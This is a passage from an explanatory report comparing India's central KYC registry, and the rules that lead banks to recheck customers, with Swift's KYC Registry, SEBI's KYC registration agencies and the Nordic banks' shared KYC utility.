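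The record had no place for some facts, such as a customer's death. Institutions could not flag a customer as dead until December 2025, more than nine years after the registry opened. Once an institution flags a death, the registry blocks further downloads of that customer's record.

### Why old customers arrive late

Banks had to upload every new individual account from January 2017 and every new company account from April 2021. The Reserve Bank of India chose a slower route for older accounts. A bank uploads the record when it next refreshes the customer's file, or earlier if the customer supplies new information. Canara Bank's *What is CKYCRR?* gives customers the same explanation. The slower route spared banks from finding and scanning hundreds of millions of paper files at once.

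A bank must refresh the file of a high-risk customer at least every two years, a medium-risk customer every eight and a low-risk customer every ten. At those intervals, the last high-risk individuals from before 2017 were due to enter the registry by the end of 2018 and the last medium-risk ones by the end of 2024. A low-risk customer whose bank last refreshed the file in December 2016 is due for a refresh only this month, and the central bank allows a further year for low-risk individuals, so that record may not arrive until December 2027. The registry therefore took in new and high-risk customers before the settled, low-risk ones whose records other banks could most safely reuse.

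A bank can refresh a low-risk customer's record without checking it. If nothing has changed, the customer can declare this through a banking app, provided the bank holds unexpired documents that meet current standards. Long intervals also let addresses go out of date. At an invented rate of three customers in a hundred moving each year without telling the bank, about one low-risk record in seven would have an old address five years into the ten-year cycle. The European Union's new rules allow at most five years between refreshes for any customer.

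Company records may be the last to enter the registry, although they would save other banks the most money. If a bank last refreshed a low-risk company's file in March 2021, just before the registry began taking company records, that file may not be added until March 2031.

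## Why Indian banks kept checking customers already in the registry

When a customer applies for a car loan, the lender can download a record that her savings bank has already checked, and Indian rules require the lender to use it. Lenders have still kept asking customers for their papers, partly because of blurred scans and old addresses. Another reason is that the Reserve Bank of India's customer-check directions for commercial banks, reissued on 28 November 2025, also give banks good reasons not to reuse registry records.

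### A duty to reuse, with exceptions

Under paragraph 23, a new customer can prove her identity in any of three ways. She can use Aadhaar, show another official document such as a passport, or give her 14-digit registry identifier and consent to the bank downloading her record. She must also supply her tax number, or a form in its place.

Paragraph 65(10) makes this option a duty. The bank must use the record and may ask for the same documents again only if the customer's information has changed, the record is incomplete or below current standards, or a document has expired. It may also ask again if it "considers it necessary" to verify the customer's identity or address, carry out enhanced due diligence or build a risk profile.

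A supervisor could test the first three exceptions against the record. The last depends on the bank's own opinion, and it covers identity, the main thing the record is supposed to prove. A bank that distrusts the registry could use it for every customer. Paragraph 18 requires an officer to record the reason for rejecting an application, but paragraph 65 doesn't require a bank to record why it asked for papers again, so a supervisor would struggle to tell whether the bank had considered the exception or asked out of habit.

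Banks had a motive to use the exception because paragraph 22 left them responsible for mistakes in a third party's checks. The paragraph lets a bank rely on a third party's customer due diligence, on conditions close to FATF's, and the bank may get the record from the registry instead of the third party. India doesn't require the written agreement that the European Union does, but the relying bank likewise keeps "ultimate responsibility for customer due diligence".

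Until the end of 2025, relying on a bad record could get a bank in trouble with its supervisor, whereas asking Meera for her passport unnecessarily might only annoy her. The directions allow much freer reuse within a single bank, where the institution that made the check is also responsible for it. A check by one branch is valid at every other branch, and an existing customer who opens a second account does not need to be identified again.

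The central bank forbids banks from reusing records that began with a code sent to the customer's phone. Under paragraph 25(8), the customer must also declare that she has no other account of this kind anywhere and won't open one. Without these rules, she could get around the 100,000-rupee cap on her combined balance by opening ten accounts at ten banks and holding a million rupees. The registry puts the letter O in front of the identifiers for these records, according to *CKYC 2.0* (Maniyar, 2026), a blog post for an identity-technology company.

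### High risk until somebody sees the customer

Paragraph 44 puts the heaviest burden on reusing registry records. It applies when a bank takes on a customer without meeting her in person or by video, including through the registry or DigiLocker, the government's online document store. If Meera applies for the loan from home and the lender relies on her registry record, the lender must classify her as a high-risk customer and monitor her account more closely until somebody verifies her identity face to face or by video.

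The lender must also confirm her current address before the account can operate, for instance by letter, and check her tax number with the authority that issued it. The first payment into the account must come from a bank account she already holds, and she can make transactions only from the phone number she used to apply. A lender that offers video checks must offer her one first.

A video check can take Meera's identity details from her registry record if the call takes place within three working days of the download. A specially trained official must still match her face to her documents, capture an image of her tax card, vary the questions to show that the conversation isn't a recording, and stop if someone is prompting her. An auditor must then review the case before the account becomes active. The record saves Meera some paperwork, but the lender still has to pay for the official's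 time.

How much the registry saves therefore depends on how Meera applies:

| How Meera applies | What her registry record replaces | What the lender still has to do about her identity |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Her identity papers | Obtain her tax number |
| By video | Her identity papers, for three working days | Match her face, view her tax card, audit the call |
| Remotely, with no call | Her identity papers | Confirm her address, check her tax number, treat her as high risk |
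| By any route, if her record began with a phone code | Nothing | Carry out a full check |

Rating a customer as high risk costs a bank money for years. The bank must refresh her records every two years instead of every ten, which means five refreshes over a decade instead of one. Before each refresh, it must send at least three notices, including at least one letter. If a letter costs 10 rupees (an invented figure), the four extra refreshes add 40 rupees in letters alone. A video check at the outset costs 15 to 30 rupees by Puranik's figures, and would let the bank rate Meera as low risk if nothing else about her caused concern. A bank that expects to keep her for ten years should therefore do the video check even if it is certain that her record is correct.

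Puranik overstated the rule in the press in May 2023, writing that customers who had joined through the registry would have to repeat their checks every six months. The current directions set the interval at two years for high-risk customers. The six-month figure may come from confusion with a separate duty, in paragraph 41, to review customers' risk ratings at least twice a year, which a bank can do without contacting the customer. The rule also doesn't require the lender to meet Meera. The lender can leave her in the high-risk category indefinitely and pay for the extra monitoring.

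### Where the high-risk rule came from

The rule dates from the Reserve Bank of India's *Amendment to the Master Direction (MD) on KYC* (2023), which took effect on the day it was issued, 28 April. The covering letter gives four reasons for the changes as a whole: to match new government rules on money laundering, carry out an order on the financing of weapons of mass destruction, follow FATF's recommendations, and refine some existing instructions after a review. The central bank did not link the registry rule to any particular one of these reasons.

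The law firm AZB & Partners (2023) told clients on 3 May that the central bank had introduced "incremental due diligence requirements" for customers whom institutions took on through the registry or DigiLocker without physical verification. Mondaq's *Amendment to the Master Direction on KYC* lists the new measures, including confirming the customer's address, checking the tax number and classifying the customer as high-risk. All three are in paragraph 44 today.

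The new rules bewildered the industry, judging by The Morning Context's *RBI's new KYC rules confound banks*. The outlet thought they were meant to curb fraud and support the government's campaign against money laundering, but found them hard to reconcile with the government's Digital India programme. The finance ministry had appointed the registry's operator so that institutions could share checks, but the central bank was now treating customers who joined that way as high-risk. The rules also covered non-bank lenders and payment companies. Companies without branches couldn't easily meet customers in person, so in practice they had to either verify them by video call or classify more of them as high-risk.

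Puranik offered a more specific explanation. Besides the unreadable records, she pointed out that an institution needed only a person's tax number and mobile number to run a check through the registry, and she thought anyone could find both online. If she was right, an impostor who knew Meera's two numbers could have asked for a loan, and the lender would have fetched a genuine record of the real Meera. The conditions in paragraph 44 fit this threat well, because an impostor would find it hard to make the first payment from Meera's own account or to answer a letter sent to her home.

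The threat shrank in May 2025, when the registry began requiring a one-time code before each download. An impostor would now also need Meera's phone, unless an institution had changed her number in the registry without her consent, as CERSAI has warned that some do. In November 2025 the central bank reissued the directions with the registry still on the list of remote channels. It may have judged the code too weak, since anyone holding a stolen phone can read one out. Or it may have carried the paragraph over from the older directions, since much of the new document was not new.

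### The amendment of December 2025

On 29 December 2025, a month after reissuing the directions, the Reserve Bank of India changed who is responsible for an incorrect record. The amendment added an explanation to paragraph 65(10) and took effect immediately. It followed an 18 September memorandum from the government's Department of Revenue that referred in its title to the "ultimate responsibility" of institutions that use the registry.

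The institution that last uploaded or updated a customer's record is now responsible for verifying the customer's identity and address. A bank that relies on a downloaded record need not repeat those checks, provided the record is current and complies with the money-laundering rules. That bank is still responsible for everything else, including sanctions screening, the purpose of the account, the risk rating and monitoring. According to Mondaq's *RBI notifies Reserve Bank of India Commercial Banks Know Your Customer Amendment*, the central bank made similar changes on the same day for co-operative banks, payments banks, non-bank lenders and several other kinds of institution.

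This protection is broader than the American one because the directions themselves provide it, without requiring a contract or yearly certificate. It also fits awkwardly with the FATF standard, which leaves final responsibility with the relying institution. The central bank had cited that standard in 2023 as a reason for tightening its rules.

The protection clarifies what a supervisor can expect of a bank, but it gives the bank no right to recover money. If Meera's savings bank accepted a forged document and the car lender lost 500,000 rupees as a result, the lender might escape blame but would still have lost the money. The amendment therefore removes some of the reasons to check again, but the risk of an unpaid loan remains, and that may be a lender's main reason for checking.

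### What "last updated" means

The amendment makes the last institution to change a record responsible for it, and institutions must change records often. If Meera moves to Pune and tells her car lender before her savings bank, the lender sends the new address to the registry and becomes the last institution to have updated her record. But the lender relied on the savings bank's check of her identity instead of making its own, and it is unclear whether it is now responsible for that check.

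The text makes the last institution responsible for identity "and / or address", "as applicable", which can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the lender is responsible only for the address it supplied, and the savings bank remains responsible for Meera's identity. That seems fairer, but a third bank relying on the record would need to know who last changed each part of it. On the broad reading, the lender is responsible for the whole record, including a document it never examined. A cautious lender would then recheck Meera's identity before sending in a new address, or would avoid learning that she had moved. Either response would defeat the purpose of the amendment.

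The directions also leave a gap for institutions that the central bank doesn't supervise. Insurers, stockbrokers and mutual funds use the registry too, but the directions define a "regulated entity" as a bank, a non-bank lender, a payment company or another firm under the central bank's authority. If a stockbroker was the last to update Meera's record, the explanation, read literally, doesn't make anyone responsible for it, so a bank that downloads the record can't be sure of being protected.

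The directions also require a record to be "current" without defining the word. If a bank last updated a record in 2020, the next update is due in 2030 for a customer it rates as low risk, but has been overdue since 2022 for one it rates as high risk. The relying bank can see the date of the last update, but paragraph 20 tells banks to keep a customer's risk rating confidential. A bank that wanted to be safe would set its own age limit and recheck anything older.

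Poor scans also weaken the protection. A record with an illegible document presumably doesn't comply with the rules, so a bank that downloads one must go back to the customer. The protection therefore covers only the good records, which banks had the least reason to recheck.

### What the amendment left alone

The central bank inserted the explanation without altering paragraph 22 or paragraph 44. Paragraph 22 still gives the relying bank ultimate responsibility for customer due diligence, which the directions define to include verifying the customer's identity, and it expressly covers records from the registry. The explanation removes that responsibility. A bank's lawyer would probably argue that the explanation should prevail because it is newer and deals specifically with the registry, and the title of the government's memorandum suggests that it was meant to settle this question. The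 argument is good, but a compliance officer might still prefer to spend 15 rupees checking the customer again than to be the first to test it.

The conflict with paragraph 44 is harder to resolve. The explanation excuses the lender from verifying Meera's identity again, but paragraph 44 keeps her in the high-risk category until somebody verifies it face to face or by video. Paragraph 44 doesn't specify who must do this. The central bank probably means the lender itself, because most customers with full records have at some time shown an officer their documents in person. If earlier meetings like Meera's with her savings bank in January 2026 counted, the high-risk rule would hardly ever apply to customers who join through the registry.

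The two paragraphs also conflict over addresses. Under the explanation, the lender need not verify Meera's address again, but paragraph 44 requires it to confirm her current address before letting her use the account. The lender might send the letter to her home anyway, treating it as part of enhanced due diligence, for which it remains responsible.

As a result, the amendment helps most when the customer visits a branch, because paragraph 44 doesn't apply there and the lender can rely fully on the record. But a second check takes much less effort at a branch than it does when the customer applies remotely, and for remote customers paragraph 44 still gives the lender a reason to make a video call.

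The central bank could remove the conflict by accepting a face-to-face or video check that another institution had already done, if the registry recorded the date of the check. The lender would then only need to confirm that the applicant is the person in the record.

### Whether banks have changed their behaviour

Reports from 2026 describe customers still having to resubmit documents. *FinTales Edition 46* (2026), which the Indian law firm Ikigai Law published five months after the amendment, found that customers end up submitting documents again whatever the registry holds. In July, Free Press Journal's *Indian Banks, Insurers To Launch Unified Customer Identification System In August*, relaying a Reuters report, said that customers often had to do so because the central bank didn't accept registry records for all purposes. In August, Maniyar wrote that institutions had often found it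 easier to repeat a check than to trust the registry, though his post covers the system's whole history rather than only the months since December.

None of these accounts gives the share of customers that banks recheck, so they can't show whether it is half or nine in ten, or whether it fell after December. CERSAI could find out by asking a sample of banks how often they requested fresh documents after a download, and for which of the four permitted reasons.

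The accounts also disagree about the cause. Free Press Journal blamed duplicate records, missing information and the central bank's restrictions. Ikigai Law argued that differing standards are the main obstacle. The central bank, the securities regulator and the insurance regulator each write their own customer-check rules, and a stockbroker has no duty to accept a bank's check as sufficient, however good the record. Banks have seven days to send a change to the registry, while the securities regulator sets no fixed limit.

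Ikigai Law's explanation works well for Meera's first mutual fund, but it can't explain why one bank rechecks another bank's customer, because both banks follow the same directions. The high-risk rule and the quality of the records explain those rechecks better, and the December 2025 amendment did not address either.

The law firm proposed a basic record that every regulator would accept, with extra requirements for riskier products. It warned that a single standard for everyone could end up only as strict as the least demanding regulator's. A basic record would suit banks, since most of what they ask for at the start is the same for every account. But the regulators would first have to agree on whether a customer must have been seen in person, and the central bank's own rules differ on this depending on how the customer applied.

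### The second version and its missed dates

The government is also rebuilding the registry. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman announced the project in her budget speech on 1 February 2025, and CERSAI is carrying it out under a contract worth 1.61 billion rupees, according to Gupta. The registry held about 1.12 billion records in April 2026, according to *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*, so the contract costs about 1.4 rupees per record. If a fresh check costs 15 to 30 rupees, the rebuild would pay for itself, leaving aside running costs, after sparing institutions 54 million to 107 million checks. Institutions downloaded 65 million records in the year to March 2021, so that target is modest, but it can be met only if banks skip the fresh check after downloading a record.

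According to Ikigai Law, institutions now submit much of their information as PDF files, which differ in layout and completeness. In the new version they will fill in standard fields that other institutions' software can read, and live connections to the tax, Aadhaar and DigiLocker databases will replace batch uploads. Maniyar reports that institutions will also be able to suspend or deactivate bad records, which they could do little about before.

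A confidence score may be the most useful addition for a bank relying on the registry. According to Free Press Journal, each record will carry a score for the accuracy of its information and show whether an institution has verified the data. Banks could then recheck only the doubtful records, if CERSAI tests the scores against real errors. Otherwise, they cannot know whether a score of 95 means five errors in a hundred or one in a thousand. The score also raises a new question about who is responsible for errors, since the December amendment protects a bank that relies on a "current and compliant" record but does not mention one with a high score.

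The launch date has slipped repeatedly:

| Date of the report | Source | Expected launch |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Unnamed officials, in Infinity Compliance | End of February |
| April 2026 | The securities regulator, in Ikigai Law | July |
| July 2026 | Free Press Journal | August, for banks and insurers |
| 2 December 2026 | The finance ministry, in Business Standard | No date, but "the immediate priority" |

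According to The Paypers' *India to reportedly launch common KYC system for banks and insurers*, insurers were working towards a phased start in August, and a fund-management executive expected the system to reach his industry within four months. Maniyar reports that CERSAI issued a guide for institutions on 4 August, scheduled a trial run for 10 to 14 August, and planned to delete the trial data before the real launch.

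An unnamed official said in February that "some of these changes have already gone live", and by then institutions could search for records by mobile number. But these are additions to the existing registry. There is no sign that the promised first phase for banks and insurers began in August or afterwards, and the ministry's statement of 2 December is hard to reconcile with an earlier launch.

That statement followed a workshop of ministry officials and regulators. Sitharaman had prompted the workshop in October by calling for simpler, more digital checks. The ministry promised that customers will be able to use their registry number to open accounts with institutions under any financial regulator without submitting their documents again. It also acknowledged that the regulators still need to harmonise their rules, a problem Ikigai Law had identified in May.

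Even if the launch is on time, the high-risk rule will remain unless the central bank changes it. A live connection to the Aadhaar or tax database can show that Meera's documents are genuine, but not that the applicant is Meera. To address this, state-owned banks have been exploring a shared video-check service linked to the registry, so that one call could serve several banks. The directions would make that difficult too, because paragraph 27 requires each bank to keep the video equipment on its own premises, start the call from its own network and use its own trained officials.

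## Who controls a shared record: the SWIFT registry and the Indian dispute

When a customer opens a bank account in India, the bank must send the customer's record to a central registry, and the customer has no say. Banks that use Swift's KYC Registry write their own records and choose who reads them. Swift's registry has grown on those terms for twelve years, while people in India's financial industry still disagree about who should hold the shared record and what it is for.

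### A record the bank writes about itself

Suppose a fish farm in Vietnam pays Norrvik in dollars. The farm's bank, the fictional Song Lam Bank, has no American branch, so it keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York, which makes the payment on its behalf. In correspondent banking, the New York bank is the correspondent and Song Lam is the respondent. Because Song Lam is its customer, the New York bank must find out who owns and supervises Song Lam, what business it does, and how well it checks its own customers.

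Song Lam's correspondents in Frankfurt and Tokyo ask much the same questions. According to Markets Media's *Swift Launches KYC Registry*, when the registry opened, the 7,000 correspondent banks on Swift's network had about 1.3 million relationships, or about 186 per bank, and exchanged documents for each one, often every year.

A working group of 12 large banks agreed on a baseline, a standard set of data and documents meant to satisfy regulators in different countries. Song Lam fills in the baseline once, and the software leaves out questions that don't apply to its type of institution. Swift's operations staff then review the submission, and a second person checks the first one's work. They check that the data agree with the documents and that the documents meet Swift's requirements on content, format, language and date of validity.

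In its first announcement, Swift promised to verify the "completeness, validity and accuracy" of the data. The review is better at checking completeness and validity than accuracy, because the staff compare Song Lam's answers with Song Lam's own papers. If the bank left the same shareholder off both the form and the ownership chart, the two would agree. Swift also validates original documents only in English, French, Spanish and Dutch. If Song Lam uploads its articles of association in Vietnamese, Swift publishes them unchecked and validates only the English translation, if there is one, so a mistranslation could easily get through.

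Nobody else can read the record until Song Lam allows it. The New York bank requests access through the registry, and Song Lam can grant it to that one branch rather than to the whole banking group. Song Lam can withdraw permission later, and it has a log of everything that happened to its data. The system alerts Song Lam when a document is about to expire and notifies Song Lam's correspondents when its data change, according to Swift's *The KYC Registry*.

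Song Lam pays nothing to contribute or share its data. The New York bank pays Swift a standard fee for each record it opens, and all its staff can then read that record at no extra cost. When India's registry launched, it charged both sides about a rupee each, so the bank that had checked a customer also paid to share the result with its competitors.

Who writes the record matters more than the fee. An Indian bank gains little from uploading a clear copy of Meera's file, because the benefit goes to other banks. Song Lam gains a good deal from a complete record about itself, because otherwise every correspondent will chase it for the missing items, and one may lose patience and close its account. Swift's design therefore gives the contributing bank a reason to be careful that is missing from the Indian design.

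It also gives the bank a reason to leave out anything embarrassing. If the Frankfurt bank closed Song Lam's account last year over suspicious payments, Song Lam is unlikely to say so. Swift sells a partial remedy, a report called the Traffic Profile, which summarizes a bank's payment messages to and from high-risk countries. Song Lam can't alter the numbers because Swift draws them from its own network's traffic. But a bank with something to hide can choose not to buy the report, or limit who sees it. The registry also links records to news reports collected by Dow Jones, which the bank doesn't control.

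### From 20 banks to 7,700 institutions

| Date | Registered users | New users per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | More than 20 | |
| January 2016 | More than 2,000 | About 150 |
| October 2017 | More than 4,200 | About 105 |
| December 2019 | 5,500 | About 50 |
| Latest count, undated | More than 7,700 | |

The first figure comes from Swift's launch announcement, *New industry-owned utility provides secure exchange of KYC information*, and the second from Swift (2016). By October 2017 the registry's users accounted for 75 per cent of the traffic on Swift's network, according to *SWIFT aligns KYC Registry with updated Wolfsberg Due Diligence Questionnaire* (2017). The 2019 count comes from The Corporate Treasurer's *SWIFT launches user-led corporate KYC registry*. Standard Chartered's figure of over 3,000 banks in January 2019 was probably out of date, because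 it is lower than Swift's own figure for 2017.

Growth was bound to slow because the network had only about 7,000 correspondent banks. Swift has looked for other users. When the registry had about 4,000 members, Swift opened it to supervised institutions outside its network, according to WatersTechnology's *Swift Opens KYC Registry Membership*, although Swift's current page lists only Swift users as eligible. Swift also opened the registry to companies in December 2019, so the latest count includes more than banks.

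Norrvik probably couldn't join, because at least one company in a group must have its own Swift code, and few family-owned pump makers would have one. The companies that advised on the registry included BMW, Siemens, Spotify and Unilever, according to Swift's *Answers to your questions about KYC Registry*. Firms of that size deal with dozens of banks and have staff who can keep a record up to date.

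These are membership counts, so a bank that joined to satisfy one correspondent and never updated its record counts as much as one that uses the registry daily. Still, a voluntary scheme that has added members for more than a decade must be of some use to them. Three features probably explain why the registry lasted when other utilities did not.

Every bank in the registry already has a supervisor. The New York bank can look up Song Lam's licence on the website of Vietnam's central bank, so it doesn't depend on Swift alone, and a bank that writes a false record takes a risk. Meera has no supervisor, and another lender can't look her up anywhere so easily.

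The first agreements with Swift also removed one reason for banks to refuse to join, because they let banks keep ownership of their information and decide who saw it. Swift is a cooperative owned by its member institutions, which made it easier to trust with the data than a company owned by a rival bank.

Swift also kept to facts, describing its checks as "fact-based controls" and leaving the New York bank to decide whether Song Lam was a safe customer. One of its competitors in 2016, Thomson Reuters's Accelus Org ID, gave each customer a risk score. A score may save a reader time, but a bank that must justify its own assessment to a supervisor can't do so by citing someone else's. A poor score would also give a bank like Song Lam a reason not to take part.

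### What the reader still has to ask

The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a body of central banks that sets standards for payment systems, examined these utilities because banks were closing correspondent accounts and citing the cost of checks as the reason. CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016) recommends them as a way to cut that cost, but only as a starting point. A utility can't carry out customer due diligence on a bank's behalf, and some correspondents were reluctant to use one because they would remain responsible for the result. A utility may also lack information that a correspondent wants, and privacy laws in some countries may stop a bank from submitting details such as its other correspondent relationships.

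CPMI thought banks could check less if an independent auditor certified a utility's systems and controls. The Basel Committee's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), the current version of its guidance, leaves that idea out of its advice on KYC utilities. It tells supervisors not to object to the utilities, provided the correspondent keeps final responsibility. The correspondent should verify the respondent's identity from independent sources and consider looking for penalties on the supervisor's website. Depending on the risk, it should also talk to the respondent's managers and compliance officer, or even visit. The committee warns banks against treating these checks as a "paper-gathering exercise", but a registry can supply mostly documents.

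Banks have at least agreed on the questions. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks that writes standards on financial crime, first issued a questionnaire for correspondent banking in 2004 and revised it in 2017. The current version (Wolfsberg Group, 2023) starts with the bank's legal name, the foreign branches that the answers cover and the type of ownership. A privately owned bank must also give details of its shareholders or ultimate owners. *Wolfsberg's CBDDQ FAQs* (2018) explains that when the revised version came out, a bank in cross-border correspondent banking had to answer all 110 questions. Swift built the questionnaire into its registry in October 2017, so that Song Lam could answer every question there.

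The group hoped the questionnaire would become the basis of a common standard for utilities. It standardised what Song Lam tells its correspondents, but some may still be more worried by the answers than others. If Song Lam replies that it holds accounts for smaller banks, the Tokyo bank may be satisfied, while the New York bank may want to know how many there are, where they are and what they do.

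It is hard to tell how many of these follow-up requests remain. Swift has instead published estimates that the registry covers 90 per cent of the information banks need for correspondent banking and up to 80 per cent for companies, while one leaflet gives a figure of 95 per cent. Swift also concedes that local rules, the customer's risk level and the type of product mean "bilateral exchange will not disappear".

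Coverage is a poor guide to the number of requests a correspondent must still send. Suppose its list has 110 items and the registry supplies 99 of them, or 90 per cent. If the correspondent needs each of the 11 missing items in one case out of ten, independently of the others, the chance that it needs none of them for a given respondent is 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31 per cent. It would therefore write to about 69 per cent of its respondents for more information.

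The registry could still save a lot of work. In an invented example, a bank with 40 correspondents spends three hours a year on each, or 120 hours in total. With the registry, it spends 30 hours a year maintaining its record and half an hour answering a follow-up question from each of the 69 per cent of correspondents that still send one, or about 44 hours in total. A bank could therefore find the registry useful and still complain about repeated questions.

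Some banks, such as Spain's BBVA, also post their answers to the Wolfsberg questionnaire on their own websites, where correspondents can read them without asking anyone or paying Swift. This suits information a bank is happy to make public, but ownership papers and directors' details need more protection.

### India's two sets of records

The differences between the Swift and Indian registries come down to who has to take part, who writes and who pays:

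| | Swift's KYC Registry | India's central registry |
|---|---|---|
| Whose records it holds | Banks, other financial institutions and some companies | Mostly individuals |
| Who writes the record | The institution or company itself | The institution that checked the customer |
| Is contributing compulsory? | No | Yes, for the institution |
| Who lets a reader in | The institution or company, which can later withdraw access | The customer, with a one-time code |
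| Who paid at the start | The reader, after an introductory free offer | Both the uploader and the reader |
| Who runs it | A cooperative of financial institutions | An operator that the government appointed |

India has a second set of records. In 2011, five years before the central registry opened, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the securities market, created the KYC registration agencies. Each agency is a company licensed by SEBI. When Meera opens an account with a stockbroker, the broker sends her record to an agency, which verifies it independently. If the record passes, the agency marks it "validated", and the next broker or fund can fetch it without asking her for the same information, as SEBI's *Consultation paper for simplification of client on-boarding* explains.

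SEBI has been expanding this system while the finance ministry rebuilds the central one. In August 2026, SEBI's *Enabling sharing of information by KYC Registration Agencies (KRAs)* (2026) opened the agencies' records to firms in India's international financial centres, which have a separate regulator. Those firms must follow SEBI's rules when they use the records. On 25 November, SEBI made it easier for a record to count as validated and decided that the agencies should hold more information about each investor, according to Prokerala's *SEBI eases KYC norms, centralises supplementary client data to simplify onboarding* (2026).

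A week later, the finance ministry named cooperation between the central registry and the agencies as an immediate priority. According to Business Today's *One Nation, One KYC* (2026), the government's case is convenience for customers and lower compliance costs for institutions. The ministry is also looking for ways to let Indians living abroad and foreign investors complete their checks without travelling to India, according to Free Press Journal's *One Nation, One KYC*.

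Connecting the two systems won't settle who controls a record. If Meera's address is right at the agency and wrong at the central registry, somebody has to decide which copy prevails. SEBI's consultation paper proposed that brokers add a client's central registry number to her agency record, which would at least make both copies easy to find. E. S. Varadarajan of Computer Age Management Services told Bhatnagar that letting the agencies upload directly to the central registry would produce a unified system. His company's group owns one of the agencies, so it would have a part in that system. SEBI has since issued directions on such uploads, according to Maniyar.

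### Enforcement and the customer

Harsh Roongta, the adviser who complained to Bhatnagar about illegible records, also objects to the central registry's purpose. CERSAI runs the registry under the anti-money-laundering act, and Bhatnagar writes that this in effect puts it under the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering. She contrasts the registry with the securities agencies, which exist to get investors' transactions through. Roongta argues that the emphasis on enforcement discourages features that would help investors, and that the registry has become one more compliance burden.

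The Enforcement Directorate does not appear to control the registry, since the finance ministry appointed CERSAI and has been setting the priorities for the new version. But Roongta is right about its purpose. Anti-money-laundering rules require institutions to upload records, and CERSAI itself promoted the registry as a way for regulators to see all the accounts linked to a suspect.

Defenders of the central registry can reply that a shared record meant to help catch criminals can't give its subjects the control that Swift gives banks. A launderer who could withdraw access to his record would do so as soon as an investigator took an interest. Compulsory participation also made the central registry about ten times as large as CDSL Ventures, one of the securities agencies. And CERSAI sells no funds or insurance policies, whereas the agencies belong to companies that make their money from the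 securities market.

The agencies' best argument is that they check records better than the central registry, which tests only a record's format. SEBI also proposed that the agencies review each record at least every five years, half the interval the central bank allows for low-risk customers. A public operator could do both, so these practices strengthen the case for better checking more than the case for private ownership.

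### Consent ahead of the law

Customers of the central registry have one form of control that resembles Swift's, because an institution needs a one-time code for every download. According to Bhatnagar, the new version should also let them see the status of their records and alert them when an institution opens one. Alerts would be useful even with the code, because CERSAI has already had to deal with unauthorised downloads.

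The code shows that somebody holding Meera's phone agreed to a download. It doesn't limit what the lender does with the record afterwards, and she never agreed to the legally required upload. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs later use, but the government issued its rules only in November 2025, and enforcement begins in May 2027. Gupta describes this as an eighteen-month gap in which people give consent before the law is enforced.

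Consent may also mean little in practice. Meera can refuse the download and show her passport instead, but if she is sitting in a car showroom waiting for a loan, she will probably read out the code. Song Lam is in a similar position when the New York bank asks for access, because it could lose its dollar account if it refuses. Unlike Meera, though, it has a compliance department to read the terms.

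### Who gains from a cheaper check

Gupta's main worry is commercial. Banks hold the most extensive records because most people's first financial product is a savings account. Government-backed basic accounts cover about 590 million people, while India has only 53 million mutual fund investors, so most potential buyers of funds and insurance are already some bank's customers. Once a shared record makes a fresh check unnecessary, a bank can sell them a second product at almost no extra cost, and Gupta expects firms to compete over how many products they can sell to customers whom other firms signed up.

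The shared record itself doesn't favour banks, because an independent fund distributor can download it at the same price and save as much on a sale. If anything, the registry removes a small advantage banks had, which was already holding the papers. Banks still have their relationship with the customer. Meera's bank can see her salary arrive every month, knows when she has money to spare, and has her attention whenever she opens its app. The registry doesn't share any of that. A bank with ten million customers will have more chances to use the saving than a distributor with a few thousand.

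DP Singh, joint chief executive of SBI Funds Management, told reporters that the impact could be substantial even if only a small proportion of bank customers began to invest, according to Free Press Journal. His firm manages funds for the group that includes India's largest bank, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he may well be right. More people would then have savings outside a bank account, which the government also wants.

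The risk is that customers will buy the wrong products. Complaints about unfair business practices rose from 19.33 to 22.14 per cent of insurance grievances in 2024–25, or roughly 57,000 of nearly 260,000 complaints. Gupta suggests that paperwork gave customers time to ask another question, and that faster checks remove it. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured whether paperwork ever stopped a bad sale.

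In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India issued rules requiring banks to check that a product suits the customer and to give a refund if they mis-sold it. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and in August Gupta expected the new registry to run for about five months without them. The delay to the launch has nearly closed that gap by accident. If the registry opens early in 2027, the selling rules will already be in force, but the data protection law will not.

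The commercial stakes will grow if the shared records come to hold more than identity, because even an unverified income range helps a salesperson decide whom to call first. Varadarajan told Bhatnagar that future versions of the central registry may include tax declarations and even risk profiles. The securities agencies are already moving that way. SEBI's consultation paper proposed that they store each investor's income range, occupation and, if volunteered, net worth. It acknowledged that the agencies may not be able to verify all of this.

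SEBI now requires brokers to report a closed account within five working days, so that the agencies share an investor's data only with firms where she still has an account, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sebi Eases KYC Norms, Simplifies Client Onboarding* (2026). Before that, an agency could keep sending updates about Meera to a broker she had left years earlier. The new rule stops the updates, but the old broker still has whatever it received while she was a client.

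## What shared checking costs: the abandoned Nordic and Singapore utilities

The organisations that run India's registry and Swift's registry do fairly little checking, because Indian banks check the customers and banks in Swift's registry supply information about themselves. Six Nordic banks wanted a jointly owned company to do most of this work for them. It opened in September 2021, and by the end of 2023 Swedbank, one of the owners, valued its share at zero. Banks in Singapore planned a similar utility but abandoned it in 2018, before it opened, after estimating its cost.

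### A clearing house for company records

The Nordic plan began with five banks, some of which regulators had criticised for weak controls, according to PYMNTS's *Nordic Banks Collaborate To Improve AML, KYC*. Vixio's *KYC Utilities* (2022) describes the venture as a reaction to the discovery that Danske Bank's Estonian branch had laundered criminal money for Russian oligarchs. The law firm Willkie's *Nordic banks collaborate to offer KYC services* (2019) also attributes the venture largely to money-laundering problems that emerged at several of the banks from 2018.

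Danske Bank, DNB, Nordea, SEB, Handelsbanken and Swedbank notified the European Commission of their joint company on 17 May 2019. The Commission approved it on 13 June under a simplified procedure (*Case M.8934*, 2019), so merger control delayed the banks by less than a month.

Companies also wanted the service. After the scandals, Nordic banks sent them more requests for information, and more complicated ones. Some companies had as many as three full-time employees supplying documents to banks, according to a survey of treasurers reported in *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage*, a 2020 S&P Global article reprinted by BIIA. Marit Bø Bornstein, who became the joint company's chief executive that March, said corporate customers asked her almost weekly when it would open.

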